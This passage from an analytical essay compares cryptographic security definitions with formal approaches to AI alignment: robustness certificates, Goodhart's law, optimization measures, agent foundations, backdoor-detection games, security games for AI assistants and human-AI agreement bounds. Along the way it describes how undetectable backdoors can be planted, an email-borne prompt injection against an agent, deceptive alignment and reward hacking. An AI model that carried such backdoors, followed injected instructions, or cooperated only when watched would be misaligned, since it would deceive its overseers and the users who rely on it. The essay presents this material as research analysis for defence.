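Even with such a clear definition, researchers went through the same cycle as the designers of early ciphers. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had just accepted. The designers claimed, without proof, that all nine were secure even against an attacker who knows everything about the classifier. Athalye and his colleagues defeated six completely and one partially. In a 2025 position paper, Javier Rando, Jie Zhang, Carlini and Florian Tramèr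 wrote that progress had been slow even on this "toy" problem, and that weak evaluations had often held it back.

### Certified robustness

Some researchers turned to proofs. A classifier has certified robustness for an image if someone has proved that no change to the image below a given size can alter the label it receives. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published a precise guarantee for a method called randomized smoothing. The method makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to every colour value in each copy, labels each copy with an ordinary classifier, and returns the most common label.

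Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and p₂ the probability of the runner-up. No change smaller than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, because a normally distributed quantity is less than 1.28 standard deviations above its average 90 percent of the time.

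Suppose colour values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5, and 90 percent of the noisy copies are classified as "stop sign" and the other 10 percent as "yield sign". Then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. The formula works because a small change to the image shifts its noisy copies only slightly compared with how widely the noise spreads them. On a normal curve, the 90 percent share for "stop sign" corresponds to 1.28 standard deviations. A change of size 0.5, one standard deviation of the noise, can lower this to 0.28 at worst, which corresponds to a share of 61 percent. A change of size 0.64 can lower the share to one half, so the guarantee ends there. In practice, the probabilities have to be estimated from a finite number of copies, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

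The idea is close to differential privacy, which also adds noise so that a small change in the input can have only a small effect on the output probabilities. Mathias Lécuyer and colleagues had earlier used differential privacy to obtain a guarantee of this kind.

The certificate covers every attack within the limit, including those not yet invented, so it ends the cycle of defence and attack within that limit. But the limit is very small. A typical photograph in these experiments has about 150,000 colour values, and a change of size 0.64, spread evenly, alters each of them by less than half a step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Changing a single colour value from its minimum to its maximum exceeds the limit. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and his colleagues could certify the correct label at a radius of 0.5 for only 49 percent of the test images.

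Real attackers have no reason to keep changes this small. Gluch and colleagues list stickers on a stop sign, different lighting, and stretching or turning the picture. These changes all go far beyond any plausible limit, yet a person still sees a stop sign. Removing the limit would let the attacker repaint the stop sign as a yield sign, and no classifier could be expected to recognize it as a stop sign after that. The attack model should allow every change that leaves the object the same, but nobody has managed to define "the same object" formally.

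Goldwasser, one of the inventors of semantic security, and her colleagues took another approach in 2020. They let the adversary submit any image, but allowed the classifier to answer "I don't know". Their method looks for two rules that both fit all the training images but disagree about the new one. If it finds such a pair, it gives no answer. Otherwise it gives the label that all the fitting rules agree on, which must be correct if the true rule is one of them. With enough training data, the method rarely abstains on ordinary images.

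This avoids having to define "the same object", but it assumes that the true rule belongs to a known and fairly simple class, which nobody can verify for road signs. The guarantee also allows the classifier to abstain on every sign with a sticker on it, which is safe for a car only if someone else can take over.

### Why one definition fits better than the other

Both definitions compare two inputs that are close. In differential privacy, two databases are close if they differ in one person's record, which is what people worry about when they decide whether to take part. The definition doesn't depend on what the records mean or which facts are embarrassing, so the publisher no longer has to guess what an attacker knows. The guarantee is weaker for groups, but one can calculate how much weaker from the definition. If five members of a family all take part in the clinic's study, the factor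 for the whole family is exp(2.5), or about 12.

The distance between two images' pixel values is a poor proxy for whether they look alike to a person. Moving a detailed photograph one pixel to the left can change thousands of colour values without anyone noticing. Rogaway's advice to be generous to the adversary doesn't help either. Cryptographers could let the adversary have any ciphertext decrypted except one without harming honest users. But an adversary who may change an image in any way can change what it shows, and then the right answer is no longer fixed.

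Differential privacy also leaves out a harm people care about, the young smoker's higher insurance premium. Dwork left it out on purpose, because a definition that prevented it would have kept doctors from learning that smoking causes cancer. The small-change definition, by contrast, leaves out the sticker on the stop sign only because nobody knows how to include it.

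## The proposal for one formal account of goals and optimization

The researchers who certified image classifiers limited the size of changes to an image because they couldn't define "the same object". Size was a proxy, a quantity used in place of the one people care about. Supporters of a unified account of misalignment think AI systems go wrong mainly because developers rely on proxies, and they want definitions to replace those proxies.

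### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them to control something. People now usually quote his law in a later form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguished four ways this can happen. A basketball coach who judges players by height could run into all of them:

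- **Regressional.** Height goes only loosely with skill, so the tallest candidate is probably not the best player.
- **Extremal.** Taller people usually play better, but the very tallest often have medical conditions that make it hard to run.
- **Causal.** The coach gives the team thick-soled shoes, which make the players taller but no better.
- **Adversarial.** Candidates who want the salary find out about the rule and lie about their height.

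*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in agent foundations, calls the regressional variant the easiest to deal with, because statistics can correct for it. Suppose a coach scores candidates, and each score is skill plus an unrelated error, with both following normal curves of the same width. A candidate who scores 4 points above the mean then has an expected skill 2 points above the mean. The coach should expect less skill than the raw score suggests, but the highest scorer is still the best choice. Extremal failures are harder to foresee because the relationship between the measure and the goal changes outside the range anyone has observed. *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* nevertheless treats both as mistakes that designers should be able to avoid.

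Whether a stronger search helps or harms depends partly on how common very large errors are. They are extremely rare in a normal distribution, which has a light tail, and much more common in a distribution with a heavy tail. For example, most errors in customer ratings are small, but a system that finds a way to edit the ratings database can give itself any score. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that heavy-tailed errors can make further optimization useless or even harmful. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarizes such results and reports that optimization remains useful if the goal has a heavier tail than the error.

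El-Mhamdi and Hoang assumed that the error is unrelated to the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped this assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025). In one of their examples, the goal and the error both follow normal curves, and the goal varies more than the error. The goal then keeps rising as one selects for higher scores, even though the correlation between goal and score among the top scorers falls towards zero. In their other example, the error has a heavy tail and tends to be largest where the goal is smallest. In one version, the goal averages 1 over all outcomes but only about 1/10,000 over outcomes that score above 100, so selecting for such scores means selecting almost entirely for error.

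None of these theorems covers the adversarial variant. Majka and El-Mhamdi write that they considered no malicious player. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), an experimental study of language models trained against a learned measure of quality, also left out this variant. The models it studied were too weak to manipulate the measure deliberately, and it cautioned that the results might not hold for stronger ones. The adversarial variant is missing partly because it is harder to define. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* points out that the regressional and extremal variants can be described statistically, but the adversarial variant involves agents. A theorem about all four variants would have to specify what an agent is and what it is trying to achieve.

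### Wentworth's argument for "True Names"

In *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022), John Wentworth starts with a deliberately crude plan. People label an AI system's actions as good or bad, and developers train the system to produce the good ones. This can fail because people sometimes label bad actions as good, so the system learns to do what looks good to them. Even if every label is right, the system may learn a goal that matches the labels only in situations like those in training. For example, evolution selected people for having children, but people use condoms.

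Wentworth thinks both problems become serious only when someone optimizes hard. He then expects results like those in a well-known story about a Soviet nail factory, which made vast numbers of tiny, useless nails when planners rewarded quantity and nails like lumps of steel when they rewarded total weight.

Wentworth disagrees with the many people who conclude that every measure must eventually fail like this, and his counterexample is a side channel. Suppose engineers fear that a device leaks its internal signals by radio, so they design it so that the radio signal and the internal signals are uncorrelated. An eavesdropper can still learn something by using more complicated statistics. If the engineers instead make the mutual information between the two zero, no eavesdropper can learn anything about the internal signals from the radio signal.

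For example, let the internal signal X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the radio signal be Y = X². The correlation is zero because X and X × Y both average 0. But an eavesdropper who sees Y learns whether X is 0, which raises her chance of guessing X correctly from 1/3 to 2/3.

Mutual information compares how often each pair of values occurs with how often it would occur if the signals were unrelated:

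I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) × log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))]

The pair (0, 0) occurs a third of the time, compared with 1/9 for unrelated signals, a ratio of 3. The pairs (−1, 1) and (1, 1) each occur a third of the time, compared with 2/9 for unrelated signals, a ratio of 1.5. The sum is (1.585 + 0.585 + 0.585)/3, or about 0.92 bits. The sum is zero only if every ratio is 1, in which case Y changes none of the probabilities for X, the condition Shannon called perfect secrecy.

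Wentworth calls a formulation that withstands this kind of pressure a "True Name". For the problem of bad labels, he wants the True Name of human values or of a substitute such as corrigibility, which roughly means that a system lets people correct it. For the problem of learned goals, he wants True Names for goals and optimizers, so that developers can inspect a trained system for unintended goals. Work on these leads to more basic concepts, such as world models, abstraction and counterfactuals. He expects other alignment plans to need these concepts too, which is the main reason to hope that one theory could serve them all.

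He admits that people sometimes succeed without a True Name. Markets and reputations led factories to make good nails before anyone had a mathematical theory of markets, and the one-time pad seemed obviously secure long before anyone proved it was. But people also often got markets and encryption badly wrong. Alignment failures may look fine at first, so developers might not notice them until it is too late.

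The radio example shows that some definitions survive any amount of pressure, but it is weaker evidence that a definition of goals could. An engineer who uses mutual information has already decided which two signals matter, so a device whose radio signal reveals nothing might still leak information through its power use. The definition also doesn't involve what the eavesdropper wants, whereas Wentworth needs to define what it means for a system to want something.

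### Yudkowsky's security mindset and Kosoy's theory of agents

Agent foundations grew up around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, draws a different lesson from cryptography. He thinks AI safety needs the security mindset, the habit of asking how a design could fail. Unlike a bridge builder, who needs only one design that stands up, a cryptographer needs a design that defeats every attack. Yudkowsky grants that an AI system shouldn't be an adversary if its designers succeed, but they still have to ask whether it could score well in a way they didn't foresee.

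One of Yudkowsky's examples is a suggestion by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who thought that a system rewarded for getting better at compressing its observations would take up science and art. Yudkowsky argues that the system could earn more reward by building devices that encrypt long strings of zeros and later reveal the key. The encrypted strings look random, so the system can hardly compress them until it gets the key, when it can compress them to almost nothing.

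Another example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical design for a general intelligence that maximizes a reward signal. Hutter imagined that its creators would control the signal, but his student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by seizing control of the signal itself. Because the design was fully formal, nobody could reply that Hutter had meant something else. Rogaway similarly argued that definitions help people find attacks. This is a good reason to state proposals precisely, but many separate definitions would meet that need as well as one general theory.

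Vanessa Kosoy is one of the few researchers working directly on a general theory. In an interview with Will Petillo, she describes an agent as a system that has goals, learns sophisticated models of the world and uses them to make long-term plans. Her learning-theoretic agenda aims to turn this description into a mathematical definition. It starts from AIXI and the theory of reinforcement learning, which studies how systems learn from rewards. It also uses computational learning theory, which studies how much data and computing time a learner needs.

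Kosoy wants the theory to cover people and possible aliens as well as machines, because the algorithms that eventually become dangerous may not be today's and because she may want to use the theory to define how an AI system could learn people's values. She concedes that nobody has a good mathematical explanation of why neural networks, the programs behind current AI, learn so well. Training one network to imitate another is sometimes provably infeasible, yet networks often succeed on real problems. The real world presumably has some structure that makes it learnable, but nobody has described it. A theorem about the worst case can't explain why typical learning problems are easy, nor can it show that typical problems are hard, which is what Diffie and Hellman needed for cryptography.

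### Measuring optimization in bits

Optimization is one of the concepts on Wentworth's list, and it has a candidate definition simple enough to check by hand. Yudkowsky proposed it in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). One ranks all possible outcomes, counts those at least as good as the one that happened, and calculates

bits = log₂(number of possible outcomes / number at least as good)

Suppose there are 1,024 routes to the airport. A driver who takes the fastest scores log₂(1,024/1), or 10 bits, and one who takes the sixteenth fastest scores log₂(1,024/16), or 6 bits. Each additional bit halves the number of routes that are at least as fast as the one chosen. The score doesn't depend on how the driver chose, so the same measure applies to a person, a computer or biological evolution.

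The user has to supply a ranking and a baseline, meaning what would happen without optimization. If the driver charges by the minute and prefers slow routes, the fastest route ranks last and scores log₂(1,024/1,024), or 0 bits. Counting routes assumes a baseline in which all of them are equally likely. If the baseline is instead an ordinary driver who takes the fastest route half the time, and faster routes rank higher, taking the fastest route scores only 1 bit.

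Yudkowsky recognizes that a ranking can be chosen to give any outcome a high score. Any sequence of 30 coin tosses is one of about a billion, so it scores 30 bits under a ranking that puts it first. He answers that describing a mind's preferences and power should shorten the whole description of events. A ranking that favours one random-looking sequence takes about 30 bits to describe, as many as the sequence itself, so it saves nothing.

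The baseline is harder to justify. In the comments on a later post, *Optimisation Measures* (August 2023), a reader quotes a passage from *Meaning & Agency* about a friend driving to an airport. To construct the baseline, we have to imagine the friend turning at random while the rest of the world stays the same. This requires knowing which part of the world is the agent, and a general method would probably need an "agency detector". The measure can therefore help confirm a suspected agent, but it can't find one.

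Cryptographers had a similar problem with the probabilities of messages, and avoided it by requiring security for every distribution. That doesn't work for rankings, because every outcome is best under some ranking, so if any ranking were allowed, everything would count as a perfect optimizer.

### The search for a better measure

*Optimisation Measures* and an earlier review, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (May 2023), looked for a theory of optimization modelled on Shannon's theory of information. Both use a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is. They compare the probabilities of the outcomes after an action with their probabilities by default. *Optimisation Measures* sets six formal requirements:

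- Small changes in the utilities or probabilities change the score only slightly.
- Multiplying every utility by the same positive number doesn't change the score.
- Adding the same number to every utility doesn't change it either.
- An action that leaves the expected utility unchanged scores zero.
- An action with a higher expected utility scores higher.
- Choosing between two actions at random scores the corresponding average of their scores.

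Yudkowsky's measure fails three of these, including the one about higher expected utility. Suppose three outcomes with utilities 0, 3 and 4 are equally likely by default. A safe action gives 3 for certain, while a gamble gives 0 or 4 with equal probability, for an average of 2. The safe action has the higher expected utility, but it scores only log₂(3/2), or 0.58 bits. The gamble scores 0 bits half the time and log₂ 3 bits the other half, for an average of 0.79 bits.

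The main result is that any measure that meets all six requirements is just expected utility with a different zero point and scale. The researchers had hoped for a measure that would give new insight, as Shannon's did for probability. They call the result only moderately strong evidence against that hope, because a clever choice of scale might still produce something interesting.

Scott Garrabrant suggested giving up the sixth requirement. His measure uses a standard formula for how far one set of probabilities is from another. It gives an action credit only for the smallest departure from the default that would have been at least as good. The two measures disagree even about a switch that is on or off with equal probability by default and that someone wants on:

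| Chance that the switch ends up on | Yudkowsky's measure | Garrabrant's measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2, the default | 0.5 bits | 0 bits |
| 3/4 | 0.75 bits | 0.21 bits |
| 1 | 1 bit | infinite |

Yudkowsky's measure assigns half a bit of optimization to doing nothing. Garrabrant's becomes infinite because the last row rules out an outcome that was possible by default. Cryptographers gained some confidence in semantic security when other definitions turned out to be equivalent to it, but these measures of optimization have not turned out to be equivalent.

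Both measures also take a ranking or a utility function as given, but a theory of misalignment has to work out what a system's goals are. *Optimisation Measures* gives two opposite reasons why its project may be misguided. Utility functions might already be the True Name of optimization, or the True Name might have nothing to do with them.

### Whether the right definition exists

Public-key encryption can't make the mutual information zero, as Wentworth's example requires, so cryptographers settled for security against adversaries with limited computing time. Wentworth could reply that semantic security is also a True Name, since it covers every method such an adversary might use. That is fair, but it suggests that a definition for alignment might hold only up to some amount of optimization. Someone would then have to estimate how hard a future AI system can search. Cryptographers can choose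 longer keys when computers get faster, but there is no obvious way to strengthen a definition of human values when AI systems can search harder.

A precise concept may also be the wrong one. One critic points to tiling agents, a mathematical model of agents that build successors and prove things about them. The model may be right about such agents, but a proof about an AI system's successors isn't what people need from it. The critic adds that physicists already knew the laws that govern proteins, yet predicting how proteins fold took a different kind of work, which produced the AI system AlphaFold. A defender of True Names replied that every concept looks messy before someone clarifies it, and that much of Newton's early writing on optics was just a list of facts. The theorem about image classifiers supports the critic, since it covered only small changes to an image and attackers could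 make larger ones.

Agency may also lack a single definition. *We are confused about agency*, an essay by someone closely involved in agent foundations, compares agency to life. Nearly all living things share some principles, such as evolution, but work through many different mechanisms. The author thinks expected utility describes ideal agents well but sees no reason to expect an equally clean theory of agents with limited computing power.

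One commenter objected that the flaws in expected utility point to a better theory, much as problems in physics pointed to Einstein's. Another argued that a theory of limited agents should become the theory of ideal agents as the limits disappear. The author answered that a good theory would have this property if it existed, but that this doesn't show that one exists.

The essay's most useful argument is that alignment researchers might need a theory of only one carefully designed agent, not of agents in general. It is often easier to design one thing that works predictably than to check whether an arbitrary thing works. For instance, programmers can write programs that they can verify, although no method can verify every program. The argument is strong if developers can choose such a design. But Wentworth wants to inspect systems that developers have already trained, so he needs a definition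 that covers whatever the training produced.

### The dispute over experiments

In August 2025, Alex Altair argued in *Agent foundations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that experiments have no role in his research. Powerful agents didn't exist yet and would be too dangerous to test, and he thought existing AI models didn't show what he wanted to understand. He compared his work to Alan Turing's 1936 paper, in which Turing worked out without experiments what computers could do. He admitted that researchers in his field were still unsure which mathematical objects to study.

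An anonymous commenter replied that Altair already had two test cases, people and current AI models. If a theory explains nothing about either, the commenter saw little reason to trust it about the first dangerous systems. The commenter also suspected that few intuitive ideas have a definition as clean as computation's. Someone else listed other concepts that came from thought, including some of Galileo's and Einstein's, and the commenter answered that experiments had later corrected or confirmed them. In a similar debate under *Agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy*, a defender argued that nobody can experiment on a superintelligence before one exists.

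*Bunk in AF* (June 2026) rejects the compromise that agent foundations needs "more empirical grounding". It argues that either agency has a self-contained theory, as computation does, or the field has no real subject and researchers should do empirical work on something else. Supporters and critics agree that some of the field's work is worthless, but supporters regard this as normal for a young field. *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations*, from the same month, complains that the field's progress hasn't made its goal feel any closer, but also that nobody has shown the goal to be unreachable.

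The history of cryptography doesn't fit this either-or choice. Goldwasser and Micali defined semantic security without experiments, which supports Altair. But they could test their ideas on existing schemes such as RSA and Rabin's, and cryptographers later learned from attacks on real systems what their definitions had left out. Cryptographers could prove theorems without experiments, but they had to examine real computers to find out whether their definitions fit. A theory of agency would need the same check, and Wentworth himself requires that researchers establish a True Name "both empirically and mathematically".

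## Separate formal threat models for AI systems

A researcher can formally define one kind of AI failure without first settling what an agent is. The definition still has to specify an object, an attack model and a winning condition. Since 2024, several groups have written such definitions for hidden triggers in trained models, attacks on AI assistants, and disagreement between people and AI systems about goals.

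### A game about hidden triggers

A backdoor is a change to a trained model that makes it behave differently on certain inputs, called triggers. For example, a bank's loan-approval model might work normally except that it approves anyone who asks for exactly $48,213. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies when a defender can recognize a trigger as it arrives. It frames the problem as a game involving a class of functions, each of which returns 0 or 1 for every string of n bits.

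1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, decides how likely each input is and picks a function f from the class.
2. The game draws an input at random with those probabilities. This is the trigger.
3. The attacker picks a second function f* from the class. It must disagree with f on the trigger, but the two may disagree on at most a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a new random input, or f* with the trigger.
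5. The defender says which.

The defender can read the whole function and try it on random inputs. The attacker has to build a backdoor for whatever amount the game draws, such as $48,213, and can't choose the amount.

It also matters that the attacker picks f before seeing the trigger. Suppose every function in the class answers 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others. An attacker who saw the trigger first could make f answer 1 on the trigger and f* answer 1 on some other random input. In both cases the defender would receive a function that answers 1 on a single input, along with an unrelated random input, so he could only guess.

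The defender judges a particular input because inspecting the model alone is not always enough. In 2022 Goldwasser and three colleagues showed how to plant backdoors that no efficient defender can find by examining the model.

### When the defender can win

Without limits on computing time, the answer depends on the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which its functions can produce every possible pattern of answers. If it is 100, the attacker can make those 100 inputs equally likely, pick a random pattern of answers for f, and reverse the answer on the trigger to get f*. The two functions disagree on only 1 percent of inputs, but f* is also a random pattern, so the defender can't do better than guess.

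If the backdoor affects far fewer inputs, the defender can win by learning. He collects examples of the function's outputs, uses a learning algorithm to predict the output for the input he was given, and compares the prediction with the function's actual output. The examples might include an input on which f* disagrees with f, which could make the prediction wrong. He therefore limits the number of examples in each round and takes a majority vote over repeated rounds. With a VC dimension of 10 and a backdoor that affects one input in 100,000, he needs about 20,000 examples per round and wins at least 99.8 percent of the time.

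In general, the defender almost always wins if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension, and not otherwise. The VC dimension also determines how many examples a learner needs, so with unlimited computing time, defence is about as hard as learning.

Christiano and colleagues prove that when the defender has limited time, an efficient learning algorithm still gives an efficient defence, but the defender can sometimes do better than by learning. Their example is the decision tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input's bits and then gives an answer. Suppose all inputs are equally likely, each tree has at most 1,000 end points, and the backdoor changes at most one answer in 2⁴⁰. Any input that follows the trigger's path through both the original tree f and the backdoored tree f* gets two different answers. Such inputs are rare enough only if the two paths together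 ask at least 40 questions, so at least one path asks 20 or more. That path is almost certainly the one in f*, because fewer than one random input in a thousand follows such a long path in f. The defender can therefore count the questions the tree asks about an input and raise the alarm if there are 20 or more, which takes no longer than using the tree once.

They call this a mechanistic defence, because it looks at how the function arrives at its answer.

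### Obfuscation and deceptive alignment

No efficient defence exists for general programs if two cryptographic assumptions hold: that some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and that an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator exists. Such an obfuscator scrambles programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that behave identically. In 2021 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai constructed one from well-studied hardness assumptions.

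The attacker starts with a program that uses a secret key to compute a random-looking bit from each input. He scrambles this program to get f. To make f*, he replaces the key with a "punctured" one, which works for every input except the trigger and reveals nothing about the trigger's bit. He then changes the program to output the opposite bit on the trigger and scrambles the result.

The defender can do only negligibly better than guessing when it tries to tell f from f*. The proof compares both with a third program, which has the punctured key and the correct bit. This program behaves exactly like f, so the obfuscator makes the two indistinguishable. It differs from f* only in that bit, which looks random to anyone without the full key.

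Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system cooperates only when it detects signs that it is in training. In the analogy, f is a fully cooperative model, f* is a deceptive one, and the trigger is an input on which the deceptive model stops cooperating.

They point out that the analogy fails in part because the game makes the attacker use a random trigger, whereas deceptive behaviour would come from the model's design and training data, and nothing would make its triggers random. A defence based on learning is also unsatisfying here, since a similar learning process would have produced the deception. They put more hope in mechanistic defences, which might recognize the mechanism by which a model detects that it is in training, but they have few examples.

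The impossibility result may also be too pessimistic for this case. According to the paper, ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like the scrambled programs in the proof, although trained networks are hard to read in a looser sense. Developers also have access to the whole training process, whereas the defender in the game sees only the finished function. In the proof, anyone with the original key could easily find the trigger. The paper therefore calls for versions of the game that tell the defender how the function was produced.

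### Games for AI assistants

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) applies security games to language models and to agents that act for a user. It defines an object called the AIOracle, which covers chatbots, classifiers and agents. The AIOracle learns in one or more rounds, and in each round one algorithm collects data and another updates the model. After training, a final algorithm takes the model, a prompt and a context, and returns a result. The context can include the developer's instructions and any documents the system has retrieved.

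For an agent, the result is a program to run. If a user asks for a summary of her unread emails, the agent writes a short program that fetches them and calls the model again to summarize the text. Someone could email her "transfer $1,000 to this account" and hope the model follows the instruction.

A rule called φ determines, for every prompt, context and result, whether the result is acceptable, meaning correct, useful and harmless. Villa and colleagues first define how well the system works when nobody interferes with it. An efficient program that hasn't seen the model chooses a prompt and a context. The system is p-complete if, for every such program, the result is acceptable with probability at least p. This requirement is already demanding, because the program could train a similar model and search it for prompts that produce unacceptable results.

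The security game adds an adversary, and the attack model lists which of the optional powers it has:

1. The system collects data and learns from them, round by round. The adversary may be able to see the model after each round and replace the data for the next.
2. When training ends, the adversary may be able to inspect the finished model, or only to send it queries.
3. The adversary chooses a prompt and, if the attack model allows it, a context.
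4. The system computes a result.
5. The adversary wins if φ rejects the result, unless a second rule, ψ, classes the win as trivial.

An adversary could win trivially by training the model on the claim that elephants can fly and then asking it whether they can. The adversary's advantage is its probability of winning minus (1 − p), the failure rate that the first definition already allows. If that rate is 2 percent and an adversary who has seen the model can make it fail 30 percent of the time, the advantage is 0.28.

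This attack model is careful, and it covers poisoned training data, malicious emails and stolen models in a single game. The winning condition, φ, is much weaker. Villa and colleagues state that nobody can write φ as a program. If a user asks when her next meeting is, "after your current one" is correct but useless, and no known algorithm can tell useful answers from useless ones in general. Anyone with the public key can check a forgery in the signature game, but nobody can calculate who won this one. A developer could replace φ with the verdicts of human raters or another model, but a proof would then cover only those verdicts, which are a proxy subject to Goodhart's law.

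### Splitting helpfulness from harmlessness

Developers usually train one model to be both helpful and harmless. Villa and colleagues propose splitting φ into two conditions. A "creative" AIOracle produces a result that meets one condition, and a "boring" AIOracle accepts or rejects it according to the other. If the boring one rejects the result, the user gets an empty reply.

Their theorem shows that the combined system's failure rate is at most the sum of its parts' failure rates. If the creative part fails 2 percent of the time and the boring part 3 percent, the combination fails at most 5 percent of the time, and the same bound holds for failures under attack. Developers could then analyse each part separately, as cryptographers do with the parts of a protocol.

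But suppose the creative part writes a helpful, dangerous answer and the boring part correctly rejects it. The user gets no help, though neither part has failed. The published proof sketch attributes every failure of the whole to a failure of one part, so it works only if φ accepts an empty reply in such cases. If φ accepted every empty reply, a system that never answered anything would count as perfectly secure. Someone therefore has to decide when refusing is the right response, and that decision is much of what made the two goals hard to combine.

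The boring part is a kind of filter. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves under cryptographic assumptions that some language models can produce harmful content that no efficient filter outside the model can reliably catch. Villa and colleagues accept that the boring part may have to be about as complex as the creative one.

### Privacy against accuracy

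Villa and colleagues also prove that two goals can conflict. In a common privacy game, the adversary chooses all the training examples except one and names two candidates for the last. The system trains on the chosen examples plus one of the candidates, and the adversary sees the model and guesses which candidate was used. Let ε be the best adversary's success rate minus one half.

Suppose a system learns to tell cats from dogs from n labelled pictures. Reversing the label on one picture can hardly change the system's behaviour, or the adversary would notice. If we reverse the labels one at a time until every cat is labelled "dog" and every dog "cat", a system that learns well should end up giving the opposite answers, but n tiny changes can't add up to that. The proof shows that the system's accuracy is at most ½ + nε, provided that it treats the labels as arbitrary names. Goldwasser and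 Micali used the same technique when they changed one message into another bit by bit.

With a million pictures and an ε of one in ten million, the system is right at most 60 percent of the time. With an ε of one in a million, the bound is 150 percent, so it places no limit on accuracy. Villa and colleagues conclude that existing approaches to keeping training data confidential "fundamentally" conflict with usefulness. The theorem supports this conclusion only for the very small ε that cryptographers usually demand. Dwork had already given up that standard for databases, for much the same reason.

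They would rather identify the confidential data and remove it before training, or add a condition to φ that results must not reveal it. But both options require someone to say which information is confidential, and they treat this as another classification problem with its own version of φ.

### Alignment as agreement

*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) models N agents, some human and some artificial, with M objectives and no attacker. Each objective gives every possible state of a task a score between 0 and 1. The agents start with their own beliefs and private information, send each other messages, and update their beliefs by the rules of probability. They agree when, for every objective, any two agents' expected scores differ by at most ε with probability greater than 1 − δ. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two perfectly rational agents who start from the same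 beliefs can't disagree if their conclusions are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's conclusion, knows that the other knows this, and so on. Nayebi drops the assumption of shared starting beliefs and asks how much the agents have to communicate to agree.

Nayebi's main theorem is that such agents can always reach agreement within a number of messages proportional to the number of possible states. For some objectives, a separate lower bound requires the number of bits to grow at least in proportion to M × N² × log(1/ε).

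A small example shows where the logarithm comes from. Alice has a private number between 0 and 0.5, and the score is the sum of her number and Bob's, which both of them know. Bob has to estimate the score to within 0.025, and to succeed 80 percent of the time. With two bits, Alice can tell him which quarter of the range her number is in. A quarter is 0.125 wide, so his best guess is close enough for only 0.05/0.125, or 40 percent, of the possible numbers. With three bits she can name one of eight parts, each 0.0625 wide, and he succeeds 80 percent of the time. They therefore need three bits. (Nayebi's formula, log₂((1 − δ)/2ε), gives four, because it counts only half of the acceptable range.)

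Nayebi then multiplies the figure for one pair by the number of pairs and the number of objectives. Two people and one AI system make three pairs, so with four objectives they would need 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 bits. A hundred agents make 4,950 pairs and would need 14,850 bits for a single objective.

Multiplying by the number of pairs doesn't work, because one message can help many pairs to agree. Suppose each of the hundred agents has a private number like Alice's, and the score is the sum of them all, as in Nayebi's proof. One agent can act as coordinator. The other 99 each send the coordinator their number to six bits of accuracy. The coordinator adds up all the numbers and sends each of them the total to the nearest hundredth, which takes 13 bits. All hundred then agree to within 0.025, after 99 × 19 = 1,881 bits. So the number of bits in this example grows roughly with the number of agents,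 not with its square. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, states the same bound and leaves the proof to an extended version.

The growth with the number of objectives is sounder, since each objective in the proof has its own private numbers. Nayebi concludes from it that encoding "all human values" is "inherently intractable". But even by the larger count, a hundred agents with a thousand objectives need about 15 million bits, less than two megabytes. The number of bits becomes prohibitive only if the number of objectives is astronomical, for instance if every possible state of the task needs its own objective. The theorem doesn't show whether human values require that many. People's judgments about different situations have a lot in common, so a few objectives may cover many states. The proof also uses objectives chosen to be difficult, so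 the bound may be a poor guide to typical ones.

The number of states, D, may be the more serious obstacle. For a narrower class of methods, Nayebi gives a bound that also grows with D multiplied by the distance between the agents' starting beliefs. Forty yes-or-no facts about a situation give about a trillion states. If agents can learn each other's beliefs only by sampling, they also need about a million samples to find a disagreement about an event with a one-in-a-million probability.

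Nayebi concludes from these results that reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what people want, is inevitable in large state spaces. This goes further than the theorems, which show that people and AI systems can fail to notice rare disagreements. Nothing in the model searches for those rare states and exploits them. A system under strong optimization pressure might well do so, which makes it reasonable to follow Nayebi's advice to agree on a small set of objectives and concentrate tests on the most dangerous states.

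Nayebi calculates that one particular method would take two agents with limited computing power and one objective far more steps than there are atoms in the universe. Another method may take fewer, so this striking figure is weaker than it looks.

The model also treats agreement as success, but everyone could agree on a wrong score, or an AI system could agree and then act differently. Nayebi calls the model a best case, since real agents may be dishonest or irrational. That is a good reason to take a valid lower bound seriously, but it means reaching agreement in the model doesn't guarantee a safe system.

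### What the models share and what they leave blank

The backdoor game and the AIOracle games follow the cryptographers' template closely, and their theorems bound a probability of success. Nayebi keeps the template's precise criterion but measures the resources needed to meet it. So something like a common template is emerging, which is the loosest of the three kinds of unity that cryptographers have tried or could have tried.

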